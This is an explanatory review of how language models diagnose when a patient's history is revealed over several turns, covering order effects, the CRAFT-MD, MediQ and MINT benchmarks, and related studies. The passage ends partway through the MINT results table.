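# Diagnostic accuracy and safety of language models when a patient's history is revealed over several turns

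## Diagnosis as evidence that arrives in sequence

Medical diagnosis is working out which disease or injury explains a person's symptoms. It starts with a complaint, the problem that made the person seek help. The clinician then takes a history (questions about the symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and habits), examines the patient, and orders tests such as blood counts and scans. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are good at naming the diagnosis when they receive all of this at once as a written case. In practice the facts come out a few at a time, and a model that diagnoses well from a complete case may still handle the conversation badly.

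When a young woman has pain in the lower right of her belly, a clinician has several possible explanations in mind before asking anything: appendicitis, a kidney stone, a twisted ovary, or a pregnancy outside the womb. This list is the differential diagnosis. A missed period makes a pregnancy outside the womb more likely, while a negative pregnancy test nearly rules it out. Pain that began around the navel and then moved favours appendicitis. The clinician re-ranks the explanations after each answer and uses the new ranking to choose the next question, so an early mistake can also affect what evidence the clinician finds.

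Premature closure means committing to a diagnosis before there is enough evidence. A clinician makes this error by finding blood in this woman's urine, settling on a kidney stone and never ordering the pregnancy test. According to the review *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, clinicians can quickly become psychologically committed to one hypothesis and then find it harder to restructure the problem as new data come in.

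Triage is the separate decision of how urgently a person needs care and where they should get it. It often comes before the diagnosis. The woman above may need an emergency department while all four diagnoses are still possible. Rating the need too low (under-triage) can leave a dangerous illness untreated, and rating it too high (over-triage) fills emergency departments with people who could have waited.

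### Whole cases and cases in pieces

Most of the evidence that language models can diagnose comes from full-case tests, in which the model receives the whole written case in one message. Someone has already questioned the patient, decided which facts matter and written them down in a sensible order, so the model only has to infer the diagnosis from them.

In a multi-turn test, the model receives the facts of a case over several messages. Each piece, such as a symptom or a test result, is an evidence item (some papers call it a "shard"). At any turn, the model can commit to a diagnosis or wait, which means declining to answer until it sees more. The test therefore yields a first answer and a final answer, which may differ. If researchers also give the model the same case in a single message, any difference in accuracy comes from the delivery, since the facts are identical. They can also shuffle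 the items to look for an order effect, which is a change in the answer caused only by the order of the evidence.

### What order can change, and what it cannot

Suppose that only two diagnoses, A and B, remain. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

odds of B against A after a finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio

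The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding in patients with B, divided by its probability in patients with A. A finding ten times as common in B multiplies the odds by 10, and one six times as common in A divides them by 6. Findings are conditionally independent if, among patients with the same disease, one makes the other neither more nor less likely. Each finding then keeps the same ratio wherever it turns up in the sequence, and the final odds are a plain product:

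final odds = starting odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

A product is the same in any order, so the order of the findings cannot change the final probability. (Related findings, such as fever and a raised white cell count, need more care, because the second adds less once the clinician knows the first. A reader who allows for the overlap correctly still ends at the same probability in every order.)

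In this example, diagnoses A and B start at even odds. A laboratory result favours A by 6 to 1, an examination finding favours B by 10 to 1, and an item from the history favours B by 3 to 1. Together they give odds of 1 × 1/6 × 10 × 3 = 5 to 1 for B, a probability of about 83%. The reader in this example answers as soon as either diagnosis reaches 80%.

| Order of arrival | Probability of B after each item | Answer of a reader who stops at 80% |
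|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, examination, history | 14%, 63%, 83% | A, after one item |
| Laboratory, history, examination | 14%, 33%, 83% | A, after one item |
| Examination, laboratory, history | 91%, 63%, 83% | B, after one item |
| Examination, history, laboratory | 91%, 97%, 83% | B, after one item |
| History, laboratory, examination | 75%, 33%, 83% | B, after three items |
| History, examination, laboratory | 75%, 97%, 83% | B, after two items |

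The reader puts A at 86% and stops if the laboratory result comes first, but puts B at 91% and stops if the examination comes first. The laboratory result is a salient finding, meaning one that strongly suggests a diagnosis when seen alone, but it is misleading in this patient.

The reader who answers A has calculated correctly. Among many patients who start at even odds and have this laboratory result, about six in seven have A. Whether it is sensible to stop there depends on the consequences of continuing. An examination takes minutes, so stopping at 86% without one looks premature, but for a patient who is bleeding heavily, those minutes may matter more than the extra certainty. The reader who stops at 91% for B is luckier but no more careful, and a test that counts only right answers would not distinguish luck from care.

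Physicians also give a finding more weight because of its place in the sequence, which violates Bayes' rule, whereas stopping early is compatible with it.

### Order effects in physicians

Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998), in *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*, gave a short written case to 400 randomly selected family physicians, of whom 315 returned usable answers. The patient was a young woman with sudden painful urination. Her history and examination supported a urinary tract infection, but her laboratory results did not. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to read the laboratory results either before or after the history and examination, and asked for a probability of infection after each piece of information. After the complaint alone, the two groups gave almost the same probability, 67.4% and 67.8%. At the end, physicians who had read the laboratory results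 last put it at 50.9%, compared with 59.1% for those who had read the history and examination last. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in a hundred.

By then all the physicians had the same facts and none had stopped early, but their judgements leaned towards whatever they had read last. Psychologists call this a recency effect (a lean towards what came first is a primacy effect). The eight-point difference looks larger when expressed as odds, because the averages imply that the same evidence cut the odds of infection by half in one group and by a little under a third in the other. This conversion is rough, since converting an average probability to odds gives a different result from averaging each physician's odds. But it agrees with the researchers' own comparison of likelihood ratios, which showed that physicians gave the history and examination more weight when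 they read them last.

Earlier studies found the same pattern in harder cases. *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (Chapman, Bergus and Elstein, 1996) described a patient with a past lung cancer, a new and temporary neurological disturbance, and a normal brain scan. Family physicians estimated the probabilities of a brain tumour and of a transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain). They rated the ischaemic attack less likely when the lung cancer was mentioned at the end of the case than at the beginning. Experience did not remove the effect. *Clinical reasoning about new symptoms despite preexisting disease* (Bergus, Chapman and colleagues, 1995) likewise compared cases that gave the past medical history at the start with cases that gave it at the end. Physicians who read the history first considered it much less significant. The largest errors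 in that study, measured against Bayes' rule, came from the physicians' starting probabilities. All these judgements were made on paper, with no patient to question and no treatment to decide, so they show that order can influence clinicians' judgement but not how often it harms patients.

The usual theoretical account is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. In this model, a person treats their current belief as an anchor and adjusts it for each new piece of evidence. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, describes the model's key assumption that the same contrary evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. Supporting evidence has more impact when the belief is weak.

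A simple calculation shows why this produces recency. Suppose a contrary item halves the current belief, and a supporting item closes half of the distance to certainty. Starting from 50%, support followed by contradiction gives 75% and then 37.5%, while contradiction followed by support gives 25% and then 62.5%. The same two items lead to conclusions 25 points apart. If both items support the belief, their order makes no difference. Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996) summarize the same pattern in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, with recency for mixed evidence judged step by step and no order effect for consistent evidence. In their own experiment, 40 students judged whether an approaching aircraft was hostile, and the recency effect remained after 50 practice trials with feedback.

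The model also distinguishes between asking people for a judgement after every item (step-by-step) and asking for one judgement after all of them (end-of-sequence). Chapman and colleagues found recency in both modes and took this as evidence against the model, which they read as predicting primacy in the end-of-sequence mode. Qiao and Lagnado argue in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* that Hogarth and Einhorn predicted end-of-sequence primacy only for short and simple tasks, and recency in either mode for complex ones. On that reading, whether the physicians contradicted the model depends on whether a one-page case is a complex task, which the theory does not clearly settle.

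In their own test, published in 2025, Qiao and Lagnado asked 159 people recruited online to judge a criminal case. Participants who gave a judgement after each of eight items put the probability of guilt at 67% if the prosecution evidence came last and at 48% if the defence evidence did. Participants who judged whole blocks of evidence showed no reliable order effect. In a second study, people judged the first block item by item and the last block as a whole, and the effect disappeared. Having to give a judgement after every item seems to contribute to the recency effect, at least in lay people reading about a crime.

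A full-case test of a language model resembles the end-of-sequence mode, and a multi-turn test that demands an answer every turn resembles the step-by-step mode, so the demand for answers may itself change the result. This resemblance is weak grounds for predicting recency in models, because early evidence also influences people. *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation* (2009) describes how people may distort later information to protect a preference they have already formed. The distortion weakens as the later evidence becomes more diagnostic, and if the preference changes, the distortion starts to favor the new one.

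### Ordinary tasks split across turns

Most later work on models builds on a non-medical experiment, reported in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks (sets of test problems with a fixed way of scoring). The instructions covered six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school arithmetic, captioning tables, and summarising collections of documents. A language model proposed how to split each instruction into pieces, called shards, and the researchers checked and edited the splits. For instance, one arithmetic problem opens by asking how long it will take before a boy is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

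A second model played the user. It revealed at most one shard per turn, choosing whichever suited the conversation, and the model under test was not told that more details would follow. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out. On tasks with a right answer, a model could therefore get full marks after several wrong answers, which is more lenient than a patient would want.

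For comparison, the researchers also gave each model the original instruction in one message and, as a control, all the shards listed in one message. They ran each of 15 models ten times on each instruction in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

Performance fell from about 90% with the full instruction to about 65% in conversation. The average loss across the six tasks was 39%, which is larger than the fall from 90 to 65 suggests because it averages each task's loss as a percentage of that task's starting score. Every model did worse on every task in conversation. GPT-4.1, among the strongest models in the experiment, dropped from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries and from 91.7% to 70.7% on arithmetic. Listing the shards in a single message kept 95.1% of the original performance, so most of the loss comes from spreading the information over several turns and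 little from the rewording.

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and measured aptitude, the 90th percentile of the scores, and unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. The best and worst conversations for the same instruction differed by about 50 points. Setting the models' temperature, which controls randomness in their output, to zero still left a gap of around 30 points. An average accuracy can therefore hide large differences in the help that two people with the same problem get.

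The researchers read through the conversations and identified four habits that contribute. Models propose complete answers too early, filling the gaps with assumptions. They then rely on those earlier answers even when they were wrong. They give most weight to the first and last turns and neglect the middle ones. They also write long responses, which add more assumptions to the conversation. The first two habits together closely resemble premature closure, and the third combines primacy and recency effects.

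The number of pieces hardly mattered. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions split into two to eight pieces, the performance of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already dropped with two. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% when given the full instruction at once and 59.1% when given it over several turns. A final message restating every piece raised its score to 76.6%, still below its score with the full instruction.

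### Newer models

Microsoft released the code as *Lost in Conversation*, and several groups have since run the tasks on later models. Laban's own team found an average loss of 33% for models from GPT-5 onward, compared with 39% for earlier models, according to a February 2026 news report, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some of the newer models lost only 10 to 20% on the Python tasks.

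Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found much larger losses on the four tasks with a right-or-wrong answer. GPT-5.2 fell from over 90% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it replies, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. They put the shards in a natural, logical order, so a jumbled presentation cannot be the reason. In the most recent comparison, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured smaller losses over all six tasks: 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, against 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o under the same conditions. Because these studies differ in their tasks and scoring, we can learn little about progress by comparing one with another. Even within Li and colleagues' experiment, newer models did not always lose less. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B,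 both released after GPT-4o, lost 21.1 and 22.4 points. The model with the best single-message score also did not hold up best in conversation.

Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liu and colleagues blame ambiguity. A fragment such as "2 melt every 15 minutes" does not make clear whether the user accepts or rejects what the model has just assumed, and the simulated users rarely correct it. They argue that neither bigger models nor better training alone can close the gap. As evidence, they had another model rewrite each conversation as a single clear request, and GPT-5.2 recovered to 72.6%. A memory tool that only retrieved earlier facts barely helped GPT-4o-mini (53.6% to 56.5%), so forgetting is probably not the main problem.

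The claim about training has not held up well, because much of the loss appears to come from behavior that training can change. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to give the same answers in conversation that they already gave when they received the full instruction at once. These models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, used arithmetic problems split into pieces to train a model to keep a short running summary. Its accuracy also improved on harder mathematics and long documents.

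Li and colleagues tested how a model's earlier replies affect its later answers. They took finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply by the model with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its last answer again. The average gain was small, at 2.7 points, but results changed in both directions. Among conversations with a right-or-wrong outcome, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the model was making a second attempt. But in 40 selected conversations with the model Qwen3-14B, the edited history scored about 36 points higher than a plain second attempt. In Bayesian terms, a model's earlier guess is not a new finding and should carry no weight of its own. Here it sometimes did, although on programming tasks the earlier replies helped more often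 than they harmed. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) therefore try to find and repair only the interpretation that went wrong. In their tests, this cut the extra turns needed to recover from a failure by 46–79% compared with the best alternative. They compare such failures to a diagnosis that goes wrong because of an early misreading.

Early evidence from medical conversations was more limited and harder to interpret. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) is a benchmark of real patients' questions and follow-up questions, with answers scored out of 100. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-ups are different questions and may be harder, so these drops don't isolate the effect of conversation.

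Diagnosis also usually allows a best guess halfway through, often a correct one, whereas the snowball problem has no justified answer at that point because a needed number is missing. A model therefore has more reason to answer early in a diagnosis than in the split tasks, which could help or hurt. To separate the effect of delivery from the difficulty of the case, MINT, a medical benchmark, applies the splitting method to diagnostic cases, keeping the facts fixed while changing when they are revealed.

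## CRAFT-MD: the same cases as text and as conversation

Several tests older than MINT make the model question the patient. This is closer to clinical practice, but the model may finish the conversation with fewer facts than the written case contains, so a low score can come from poor questions or from poor use of the answers. *Guidelines For Rigorous Evaluation of Clinical LLMs For Conversational Reasoning* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) introduced CRAFT-MD, a test that helps distinguish these two causes. It began with 140 cases of skin disease. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2025) used a larger version to test four main models on 2,000 cases from 12 specialties.

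All four models are now old. The versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 date from November 2023, and the other two, Mistral-v2-7b and LLaMA-2-7b, are small models that anyone can download. Their scores are a poor guide to what a current system would achieve, but the comparisons between conditions are still useful because they separate several ways a diagnostic conversation can fail.

### How the test works

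One language model plays the patient, answering questions from the written case, and the model under test plays the doctor. The patient model is instructed to use everyday language, keep each answer to one sentence, reveal only what the question asks for, and invent no symptoms. The doctor model must ask one short question at a time about age and sex, symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and, if necessary, family history. It must continue until it is "100% confident" and then name a single diagnosis.

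Of the 2,000 cases, 1,800 come from diagnosis questions in MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Another 100 come from an online question bank on skin disease. Dermatologists wrote the last 100 for the study, which reduces the risk that they appeared in a model's training data. The researchers ran each model on every case five times, producing 10,000 conversations per model.

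The researchers then asked for a diagnosis under four conditions. The model saw the full case, the conversation it had just held, only the patient's opening statement, or the patient's side of the conversation rewritten by GPT-3.5 as a one-paragraph summary. They tested each condition with and without four answer options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Answer options | Full case | Conversation | Opening statement only | Summary of conversation |
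|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Four | 82.0 | 62.7 | 52.0 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4 | None | 48.6 | 26.4 | 13.3 | 27.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Four | 65.7 | 46.7 | 43.5 | 50.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 37.5 | 16.9 | 12.3 | 17.4 |
| Mistral-v2-7b | Four | 63.7 | 42.6 | 44.8 | 51.3 |
| Mistral-v2-7b | None | 22.2 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7b | Four | 39.5 | 31.9 | 30.4 | 33.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7b | None | 16.9 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 8.1 |

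In the conversation condition, the researchers deleted the model's own diagnosis before asking for the scored answer, so CRAFT-MD cannot test whether a model sticks with a wrong first answer. They also marked the answer wrong when a model refused to pick an option because the conversation contained too little information.

### Failing to ask and failing to combine

With answer options, GPT-4's accuracy fell 19.3 points between the full case and the conversation. The summary contains only what the patient said, so the 4.2 points that GPT-4 regained with it roughly measure the harm done by scattering the facts over a dialogue. The other 15.1 points, the gap between the summary and the full case, reflect facts that never came up or that lost precision in everyday wording. Without options, accuracy fell 22.2 points and the summary recovered only 0.8, a gain that chance could explain.

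This is nearly the reverse of Laban and colleagues' result, in which a single message listing all the pieces restored most of the loss. Their simulated user volunteered the pieces, whereas a CRAFT-MD patient withholds anything the model does not ask about. Compared with the opening statement alone, GPT-4's questions raised its accuracy by 10.7 points with answer options and doubled it without them, but they missed much of the case.

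Mistral-v2-7b had more trouble combining the patient's answers. When given multiple-choice options, it scored slightly higher from the opening statement alone than after the whole conversation. Replacing the conversation with a summary of it raised the score by 8.7 points, so the model had collected useful answers but could not use them in dialogue form.

A failure to ask does not explain all of GPT-4's 15-point drop. Some of the written cases include physical examination or laboratory findings. The doctor model's instructions mention neither, and a patient with no medical knowledge is an odd source for them. In the 2023 version, the researchers gave the model any examination findings after the conversation, before it answered. GPT-4's accuracy then fell only from 91.9% to 85.4%, and it reached 74.7% with the examination findings alone. The 2025 article describes no such step, and GPT-4's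 accuracy on its skin cases, a partly different set, fell further, from 84.1% to 73.2%.

The results by specialty also suggest that part of the accuracy lost in conversation may be due to the missing examination. GPT-4's accuracy fell least in dermatology and most in endocrinology (27 points) and cardiology (26 points), where doctors rely heavily on blood tests and electrocardiograms. This evidence is only suggestive, because the number of cases per specialty is modest.

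GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, also did worse in conversation on 74 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine's image quiz, even though it had the image from the start in both conditions. Without answer options, its accuracy fell from 49.2% on the full case to 14.5% in conversation. Removing the image lowered its scores slightly further, but the differences were not statistically significant.

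### What the answer options give away

Removing the answer options lowered GPT-4's accuracy more than presenting the cases as conversations did. On full cases, its accuracy fell from 82.0% with the options to 48.6% without them. The four listed diseases narrow what a model has to consider, and often indicate which details of the case matter. Dermatologists did not depend on this help, scoring 86% on the skin cases with options and 87% without.

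Low scores without answer options are partly due to the cases themselves. A multiple-choice question needs only one of its four options to fit best, and some of the skin cases had more than one reasonable diagnosis once the researchers removed the options. The models scored higher on cases with only one. The 2023 version also tested a list of 381 diseases, with puzzling results. In conversation, GPT-4 did better with the long list (57.2%) than with no list (39.9%), while GPT-3.5 did much worse with it (20.1% against 44.4%). A low score without options therefore reflects both weak diagnosis and problems with the format. Later researchers have revisited the comparison with newer models.

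### How well the models took a history

Dermatologists read 180 of the conversations, 45 from each model, all based on skin cases with a single most likely diagnosis. They judged whether the model had obtained the relevant history, excluding examination and laboratory findings, and whether the answers pointed to one most likely diagnosis by the time the model stopped asking questions.

GPT-4 gathered the relevant history in 32 of its 45 conversations (71%), LLaMA-2-7b in 23 (51%), GPT-3.5 in 14 (31%) and Mistral-v2-7b in 4 (9%). GPT-4 stopped with one most likely diagnosis in only 24 conversations (53%), compared with 36% for LLaMA-2-7b, 31% for GPT-3.5 and 11% for Mistral-v2-7b. In nearly half of its conversations, then, GPT-4 gave a diagnosis while others were still open, an error known as premature closure, despite instructions to be completely confident first.

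LLaMA-2-7b took fuller histories than GPT-3.5 but diagnosed far less accurately, so thorough questioning is not enough by itself for an accurate diagnosis. Mistral's figures may partly reflect how the program worked, since it ended a conversation as soon as the model sent a message without a question mark.

Higher accuracy on full written cases did not guarantee higher accuracy in conversation either. Between the first and second versions of Mistral-7b, accuracy with answer options rose by 19.6 points on full cases but by only 9.5 in conversation. Without options, it rose by 4.8 points on full cases and fell by 1.5 in conversation. Much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, still lose accuracy when ordinary tasks are given in pieces, but those tests don't show how the models would do on CRAFT-MD, where they also have to ask for the facts.

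### How simulated patients can mislead

Simulated patients make large tests practical. Johri and colleagues could run 10,000 conversations in two to three days, and estimated that people playing the patients would need about 500 hours. The results depend on how well the simulated patients play their roles, so the dermatologists checked that too.

When the written case contained the answer, the simulated patient almost always gave it accurately. The article reports 99.995% accuracy, or one error in 20,000 answers, but 180 short conversations are too few to support that precision. About 94% of the answers were relevant and complete, and the incomplete ones usually followed a message with several questions. Medical jargon appeared in 7% of the conversations and in all of the written cases.

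Questions that the case does not answer are a bigger problem. The simulated patient sometimes said it had no information and sometimes denied the symptom. If the model asks about fever and the case never mentions it, "I don't know" has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely changes the odds of an infection, but "no" is evidence against one, even though nobody established that the patient had no fever. A model that asks a sensible question the case does not cover can therefore end up further from the right diagnosis than one that never asked. The researchers acknowledge that this may make the models look worse than they are.

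The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because a simulated patient does not forget when the pain began or bring up an unrelated complaint, and it answers in single sentences. Some real patients would be harder to interview, but others would mention the decisive fact without being asked, which the CRAFT-MD patient may not do. Later simulators such as AgentClinic and ClinDEF also use a model as the patient, so their results need the same checks.

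The way a simulated patient is built strongly affects how closely its statements match the patient's record. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions, all based on GPT-3.5. The first received the record and the doctor's question with no other instructions, and only 55.9% of its statements matched the record. In one example, a patient who took no medicines claimed to have started insulin the week before. The second was also told to stick to the record, which raised the figure to 62.8%. The third split the record into single facts, let the patient only select up to two that answered the question, and reached 89.1%.

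These percentages probably exaggerate how much the first two versions invented. The automatic check looked for statements that closely resembled the record, so a bare "Yes" could count as a mismatch even when it was true. But human reviewers, who compared pairs of answers to 500 questions, also preferred the third version. Although that version is a dependable source of facts, it doesn't sound like a patient because it recites the record in the third person.

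CRAFT-MD's automatic grading also calls for caution. When questions had no answer options, GPT-4 judged whether the model's diagnosis matched the correct one. In a check of full-case answers about skin disease, it agreed with human experts 93% of the time. The grading rules are also debatable. "Lymphoma" counts as right when the correct answer is Hodgkin's lymphoma, but "Hodgkin's lymphoma" counts as wrong when the correct answer is lymphoma. A model that names two possible diagnoses scores zero, even if the conversation left both open. Grading errors on this scale are unlikely to explain GPT-4's 22-point drop, but they limit what can be concluded from the open-ended scores of the two small models, which were between 5% and 9% in every condition except the full case.

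### MediQ: answer now or ask again

CRAFT-MD tells the model to keep asking questions until it is certain, while MediQ examines in detail how the model decides at each turn whether to answer or ask. In MediQ, the doctor model starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint. It also sees the four answer options from the beginning, so it can aim its questions at them. MediQ's cases are MedQA questions, some of which ask for a treatment instead of a diagnosis, and the 140 skin cases from the first version of CRAFT-MD.

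When the prompt only offered a choice between asking a question and answering, every model answered most cases without asking anything. Accuracy was on average 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when the models received the same starting facts and could not ask questions. GPT-3.5 fell from 45.6% to 42.2% on the MedQA questions.

Li and colleagues attributed much of GPT-3.5's loss of accuracy to its repeatedly asking questions that the patient record could not answer. When the researchers removed the repeated questions and rewrote the conversation as a paragraph, accuracy rose by 5.7 points, to slightly above the score without questions. As with the summaries in CRAFT-MD, the conversation had produced useful facts that the model could not use in their original form.

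Their remedy was a separate step that decides whether to wait. They call it the abstention module, although the model always answers in the end. In its best form it works as follows:

1. The model writes a one-sentence reason why it is or is not ready to answer.
2. It rates its confidence on a five-step scale with a definition for each step. "Very confident", for example, requires enough evidence to eliminate the other options.
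3. It does this three times, and the program averages the ratings.
4. If the average falls below a set threshold, the model asks another question, with its stated reason in view. Otherwise it answers.

This raised GPT-3.5 from 42.2% to 50.2% on the MedQA questions and from 45.0% to 59.3% on the skin cases. The paper's main reported improvement, 22.3%, is a relative gain for GPT-3.5, as an earlier version of *MediQ* makes clear. The researchers also chose the threshold that scored best on the MedQA questions, which inflates the result on those questions.

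GPT-3.5 came within 5.6 points of its full-case score on those questions, but mainly because it did badly even with the full case (55.8%). Llama-3-70b, a stronger model, scored 58.5% from the starting facts, 60.9% with the best version of the module and 84.7% with the full case. Better control over when to stop therefore closed less than a tenth of the gap between the starting-facts and full-case scores. On the skin cases it closed about half, though that figure is uncertain because there were only 140 cases.

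Writing down a reason did little for the decision about when to stop, but it unexpectedly improved the next question, because the model had just written out what information was missing. *ALFA* (2025) follows up by keeping MediQ's stopping and answering steps fixed and replacing only the part that writes the questions, so that any change in accuracy comes from the questions.

MediQ also shows that a model can score well above chance from the answer options alone. Given only the question and four options, with no information about the patient, Llama-3-70b chose correctly on 46.3% of the MedQA questions and 52.9% of the skin cases. Guessing would give 25%. A model can therefore look competent even when it has learned nothing useful from the conversation. *KnowGuard* (2025) removes the options for this kind of test and has the model search a medical knowledge graph (a structured map of medical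 facts and how they relate) before it decides whether to answer or wait.

### Hospital records in a different order

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, deliberately changed the order of the evidence, which neither CRAFT-MD nor MediQ did. They used the records of 2,400 real patients who came to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had one of four conditions: appendicitis, pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas), cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The data rules prohibited sending the records to outside companies, so the researchers could not use GPT-4 and instead used models based on Llama 2, which they could run themselves. These models were weak at some basic tasks, even for their time. Llama 2 Chat, for instance, recognised only 26.5%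 of low laboratory results as low when it had the normal range beside them.

In the main experiment, the model began with the doctor's written history and had to request the physical examination, laboratory tests and scans before giving an open-ended diagnosis. Average accuracy was 45.5% for Llama 2 Chat, 53.9% for WizardLM and 54.9% for OASST, compared with 58.8%, 65.1% and 67.8% when they received all the information in one message. The models often stopped gathering information too soon. WizardLM, for example, requested a physical examination for only 64% of patients, although the guidelines for all four conditions call for one. Four hospital doctors who read 80 of the complete cases outscored every model, by 16 to 25 percentage points on average.

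However, more evidence did not always help. Llama 2 Chat diagnosed pancreatitis 21.6 points more accurately when it had the history and laboratory results alone than when it had everything. An incomplete set of tests therefore does not fully explain the lower scores in the main experiment.

Hager and colleagues tested the effect of order using the complete cases. They kept the history first and put the examination, laboratory and imaging results in all six possible orders. The largest gap between the best and worst order for any condition was 18.0 points for Llama 2 Chat (pancreatitis), 7.9 for OASST (cholecystitis) and 5.4 for WizardLM (cholecystitis).

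These are the most extreme results for each model, so the usual effect was smaller. Almost any change to the prompt also affected these models. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" lowered WizardLM's accuracy on cholecystitis by 10.6 points, about twice its largest order effect. Some of the apparent sensitivity to order may therefore be a general sensitivity to changes in the prompt.

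Stopping early cannot explain any of these order effects, because the whole case arrived in one message. The best order differed between conditions, but so does the most informative test, so this result neither establishes nor rules out a recency effect like the one Bergus and colleagues found in physicians.

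## MINT: when the question is asked and when the laboratory result arrives

MINT (Medical Incremental N-Turn Benchmark) delivers the evidence one message at a time, whereas Hager and colleagues changed its order within a single message. MINT's two main experiments vary whether the model sees the diagnostic question before or after the evidence, and how early in the case the laboratory result arrives. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used MINT to test 11 models on 1,035 exam-style cases. Three were commercial models (GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four were general models that anyone can download, and four were adapted to medicine. The models did not have to question a patient, so weak history-taking could not lower their scores, unlike in CRAFT-MD and MediQ.

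### How MINT splits a case

The cases come from five public collections. MedQA supplies 600 of them, 50 from each of 12 clinical categories. MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, supplies 174. Another 199 are skin cases from CRAFT-MD. The last 62 come from MedBullets, a question bank with five answer options per question.

The language model Qwen3-32B split the cases into turns. Its instructions were to copy each segment of the case word for word, give it one of 13 clinical labels (past medical history, physical examination, laboratory results and so on), and then rewrite it as a complete sentence, keeping the original order and not hinting at the answer. The resulting cases average about nine turns, and just over a third of them include a laboratory result. For tests of conversation length, the same model also divided each case into exactly 4, 8, 12 or 16 turns.

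Fang and colleagues checked whether any information had gone missing by joining all the pieces of each case into one message and comparing accuracy with the original text. Laban and colleagues used the same control for their shards. Accuracy fell by only 0.76 points on average, and GPT-5-mini went from 95.5% to 95.0% on MedQA. The largest losses were in weaker models on small datasets. Med42-8B, a small medical model, dropped from 61.3% to 51.6% on MedBullets, a difference of six answers.

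The check is indirect, because a model choosing among four options can often lose a detail and still pick the right answer. Fang and colleagues describe the check as limited.

### One case, turn by turn

The splitting instructions include a worked example about a 66-year-old man with fatigue. In a question-first test, the first message would contain the diagnostic question and the answer options, the second the man's age and sex, and the third his fatigue. The next two would add that he has high blood pressure and drinks three beers a day. The sixth would give his temperature and pulse, both normal.

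After every message, the model must wait, answer, or change an earlier answer. It is instructed to wait if the information is insufficient, but it makes that judgement itself and can answer at any point. A careful reader of this example would still be waiting after the sixth message. Anaemia, an underactive thyroid, depression and a side effect of blood pressure medicine could all explain the fatigue, and nothing so far distinguishes them. A real exam case would go on to give examination findings or test results that do.

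In a question-last test, the model receives the same evidence in the same order, but the question and the options come only in the final message. It therefore answers once, at the end.

In one published question-first example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a wrong option at turn 3, kept it at turn 4 and switched to the right one by turn 5. Its first answer counts as wrong and its final answer as right.

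### First answers and final answers

The table gives the results for the 600 MedQA cases, in percent. "No answer" is the share of cases in which the model abstained, meaning it had given no diagnosis by the end of a question-first test.

| Model | Full case | First answer | Final answer | No answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 0.8 | 95.0 |
| o4-mini | 95.3 | 76.3 | 93.6 | 1.3 | 94.8 |
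| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 21.7 | 91.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0 | 61.4 | 88.8 | 0.2 | 86.0 |
| Med42-70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 79.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.3 | 73.1 | 76.4 | 50.3 | 75.6 |
| Med42-8B | 72.5 | 38.7 | 48.9 | 1.8 | 62.5 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 67.9 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 11.8 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.8 | 53.0 | 58.8 | 8.5 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.3 | 36.2 | 29.8 | 27.2 | 50.2 |
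| OLMo-2-7B | 46.5 | 31.1 | 29.4 | 0.3 | 39.0 |

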